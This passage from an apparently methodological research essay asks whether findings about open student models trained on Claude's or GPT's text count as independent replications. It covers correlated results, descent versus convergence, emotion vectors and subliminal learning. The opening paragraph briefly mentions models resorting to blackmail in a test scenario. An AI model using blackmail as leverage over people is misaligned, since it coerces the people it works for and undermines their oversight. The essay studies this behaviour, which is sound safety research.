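A more practical approach is to treat the mechanism as a hypothesis about the closed teacher and test it with prompts. Suppose a researcher finds that an open student resorts to blackmail only when its features for fiction are active. If Claude works the same way, making the scenario look less like a story should reduce its blackmail rate more than other edits of the same length do. The researcher can check this through the API, so the evidence comes from Claude's own behavior. A different mechanism could produce the same result, but each correct prediction rules out some alternatives.

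### Counting replications

When a finding about Claude also turns up in several open models, those models may not confirm it independently, because some of them may have learned from text by Claude or GPT. Linguists call a similar difficulty Galton's problem. *Computational Typology* (2025) explains that languages can share a feature because they have a common ancestor or because their speakers were in contact, so they aren't independent samples. Language models can likewise share a feature because they have the same base model, which is a kind of common ancestor, or the same teacher, which is a kind of contact.

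Anthropic's *A “diff” tool for AI* (2026) describes a feature in Alibaba's Qwen3-8B that controls pro-government censorship. When researchers suppressed it, the model would discuss the Tiananmen Square massacre. They then found a feature that worked the same way in DeepSeek-R1-0528-Qwen3-8B, which, as its name indicates, is built on Qwen3-8B. They took this as confirmation that their method can identify similar behaviours across models, but given the models' common ancestry, they may have found a single feature twice. The researchers acknowledge that their method doesn't determine where a feature came from.

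Statisticians have a formula for how much correlated results are worth. Suppose researchers measure an effect in *n* models, each result has variance *σ*², and any two results have correlation *r*. The variance of the average is

(*σ*²/*n*) × (1 + (*n* − 1)*r*)

If the results were independent, it would be *σ*²/*n*. The *n* results are therefore worth only

*n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)*r*)

independent ones. For six models and a correlation of 0.5, this is 6/3.5, or about 1.7. Adding more models of the same kind doesn't help much, because the total can never exceed 1/*r*:

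| Correlation | 6 models are worth | 20 models are worth | Upper limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 6 | 20 | None |
| 0.2 | 3.0 | 4.2 | 5 |
| 0.5 | 1.7 | 1.9 | 2 |
| 0.8 | 1.2 | 1.2 | 1.25 |

The correlations in the table are illustrative, since nobody seems to have measured the real one for findings about models' internals. The nearest measurements are of models' answers. *Detecting Cryptographically Relevant Software Packages with Collaborative LLMs* (2026) reports a correlation of about 0.52 between the answers of five models sorting software packages, which makes the five equivalent to about 1.6 independent models. *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) reports an average correlation of 0.83 between the errors of 15 models on rough numerical estimates, or about 0.65 by measures less sensitive to extreme questions. Models from the same family weren't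 noticeably more alike than others, so models err together for reasons besides shared descent, including similar training text and badly worded questions.

To estimate the correlation for internal findings, researchers would have to test many findings in the same set of models and see whether the successes and failures cluster. They would also need to determine whether results agree across models because the finding is generally true or for some other reason, such as a shared teacher or method. Method could matter a great deal, as it did for Jeong's emotion vectors.

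Testing Gemma, Qwen and Apertus individually is enough to show whether all three represent pleasantness, however they came to do so. But the correlation matters for the broader claim that language models develop such a representation on their own.

An open model trained on Claude's text can serve as a stand-in for Claude or as an independent test of findings about Claude, but the better it is at one, the worse it is at the other. If the training copies Claude's mechanisms, the model is a good stand-in and a poor independent test. The evidence so far suggests that the training copies only behaviour when the two models have different bases. This makes replications in open models somewhat more convincing than the models' training on Claude's text would suggest.

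### Telling descent from convergence

Four kinds of comparison could show whether open models inherited a feature from closed assistants or developed it separately.

| Comparison | Expected result if models inherited the feature | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Base and assistant versions of one model | Weaker or absent in the base version | The base model may have read assistants' answers online |
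| Models trained on text older than ChatGPT | Absent | These models are mostly small and weak |
| Fully open models | Depends on how much assistant text the data contain | Assistant text often has no label |
| One base model trained on different teachers' answers | Varies with the teacher | Can't detect what the base model had already inherited |

Researchers have compared the base and assistant versions of models most thoroughly for emotions. In *The Geometry of Emotion Representations Across Scale, Depth, and Instruction Tuning*, Hollowell (2026) tested both versions of Gemma 2 at three sizes, and preregistered 0.15 as the smallest change in correlation that would count. Assistant training raised the correlation with human ratings of pleasantness by only 0.05 to 0.06, and lowered the correlation with arousal ratings by at most 0.14. According to Hollowell's earlier paper, Anthropic had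 applied the emotion vectors from the finished Claude model to both its base and assistant versions, and the two versions' activation patterns had a correlation of 0.83 in neutral scenarios and 0.67 in challenging ones.

These results make it unlikely that post-training on Claude's or GPT's answers created the emotion geometry in Gemma. Gemma could still have inherited it through pretraining, because Gemma 2 dates from 2024, when the web already contained plenty of text written by assistants. The six Gemma models also aren't independent tests, since Google distilled the two smaller sizes from a larger model.

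Models from before ChatGPT avoid the problem of assistant text in the training data. Hollowell's earlier paper cites a 2017 network that was trained only to predict text, roughly one character at a time, and developed a single neuron that tracked sentiment and influenced what the network wrote. Simple word vectors from 2016 also had a main direction for pleasantness, though not for arousal. Language models can evidently learn which words are pleasant without an assistant's text. These results don't settle the more interesting claims, such as that emotion vectors drive Claude's preferences. The global workspace test on GPT-2, a model from 2019, doesn't settle them either, because the model's small size could explain the failed swaps as easily as its age.

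Fully open models allow a more direct check. Van der Ben and colleagues found a direction for pleasantness in one such model, Apertus, using stories that Claude hadn't written, which rules out Claude's stories as the source of the result. Their comparison doesn't establish how much text from closed assistants Apertus learned from, but someone could search its training data to find out.

The cleanest test of what a teacher adds is to train copies of one base model on different teachers' answers. In *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities* (2026), the teachers were copies of one model with different system prompts, such as an instruction to love owls, and the students learned from their number lists. On average, training shifted each student's activations in roughly the same direction as the system prompt had shifted its teacher's, with a cosine similarity of 0.63 (1 means the same direction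 and 0 means unrelated directions). But the teachers' directions were nearly identical, so a student would have matched any of them fairly well. After the researchers subtracted what the teachers in a category had in common, the similarity was 0.31 with the student's own teacher and −0.15 with the other two. Without this comparison, 0.63 would have greatly overstated how much of the shift was specific to one teacher.

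The same precaution is necessary with ordinary assistants. In the experiment with 24 trained copies of Qwen, one direction shared by all the copies made up about half of each one's shift, so any two fine-tuned models will look somewhat alike. Models from one family can also be very similar before one is trained on another. *Latent-MOPD* (2026) compared a small student of R1 with three related teachers before training it on them, and found an average CKA of about 0.99 across most layers, so a high score after training would not have shown that distillation made them similar.

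Nobody seems to have varied the closed teacher to test a finding about students' internals. *Model self identification could be subliminally transferred*, the July 2026 experiment on what models say about their makers, had a suitable design but measured only what the students wrote. Someone could train such students again and extract emotion vectors from each. If the vectors differed more between teachers than between repeated runs with one teacher, that would be evidence that students inherit them from the teacher. With 1,000 short answers per teacher, the training text would cost very little.
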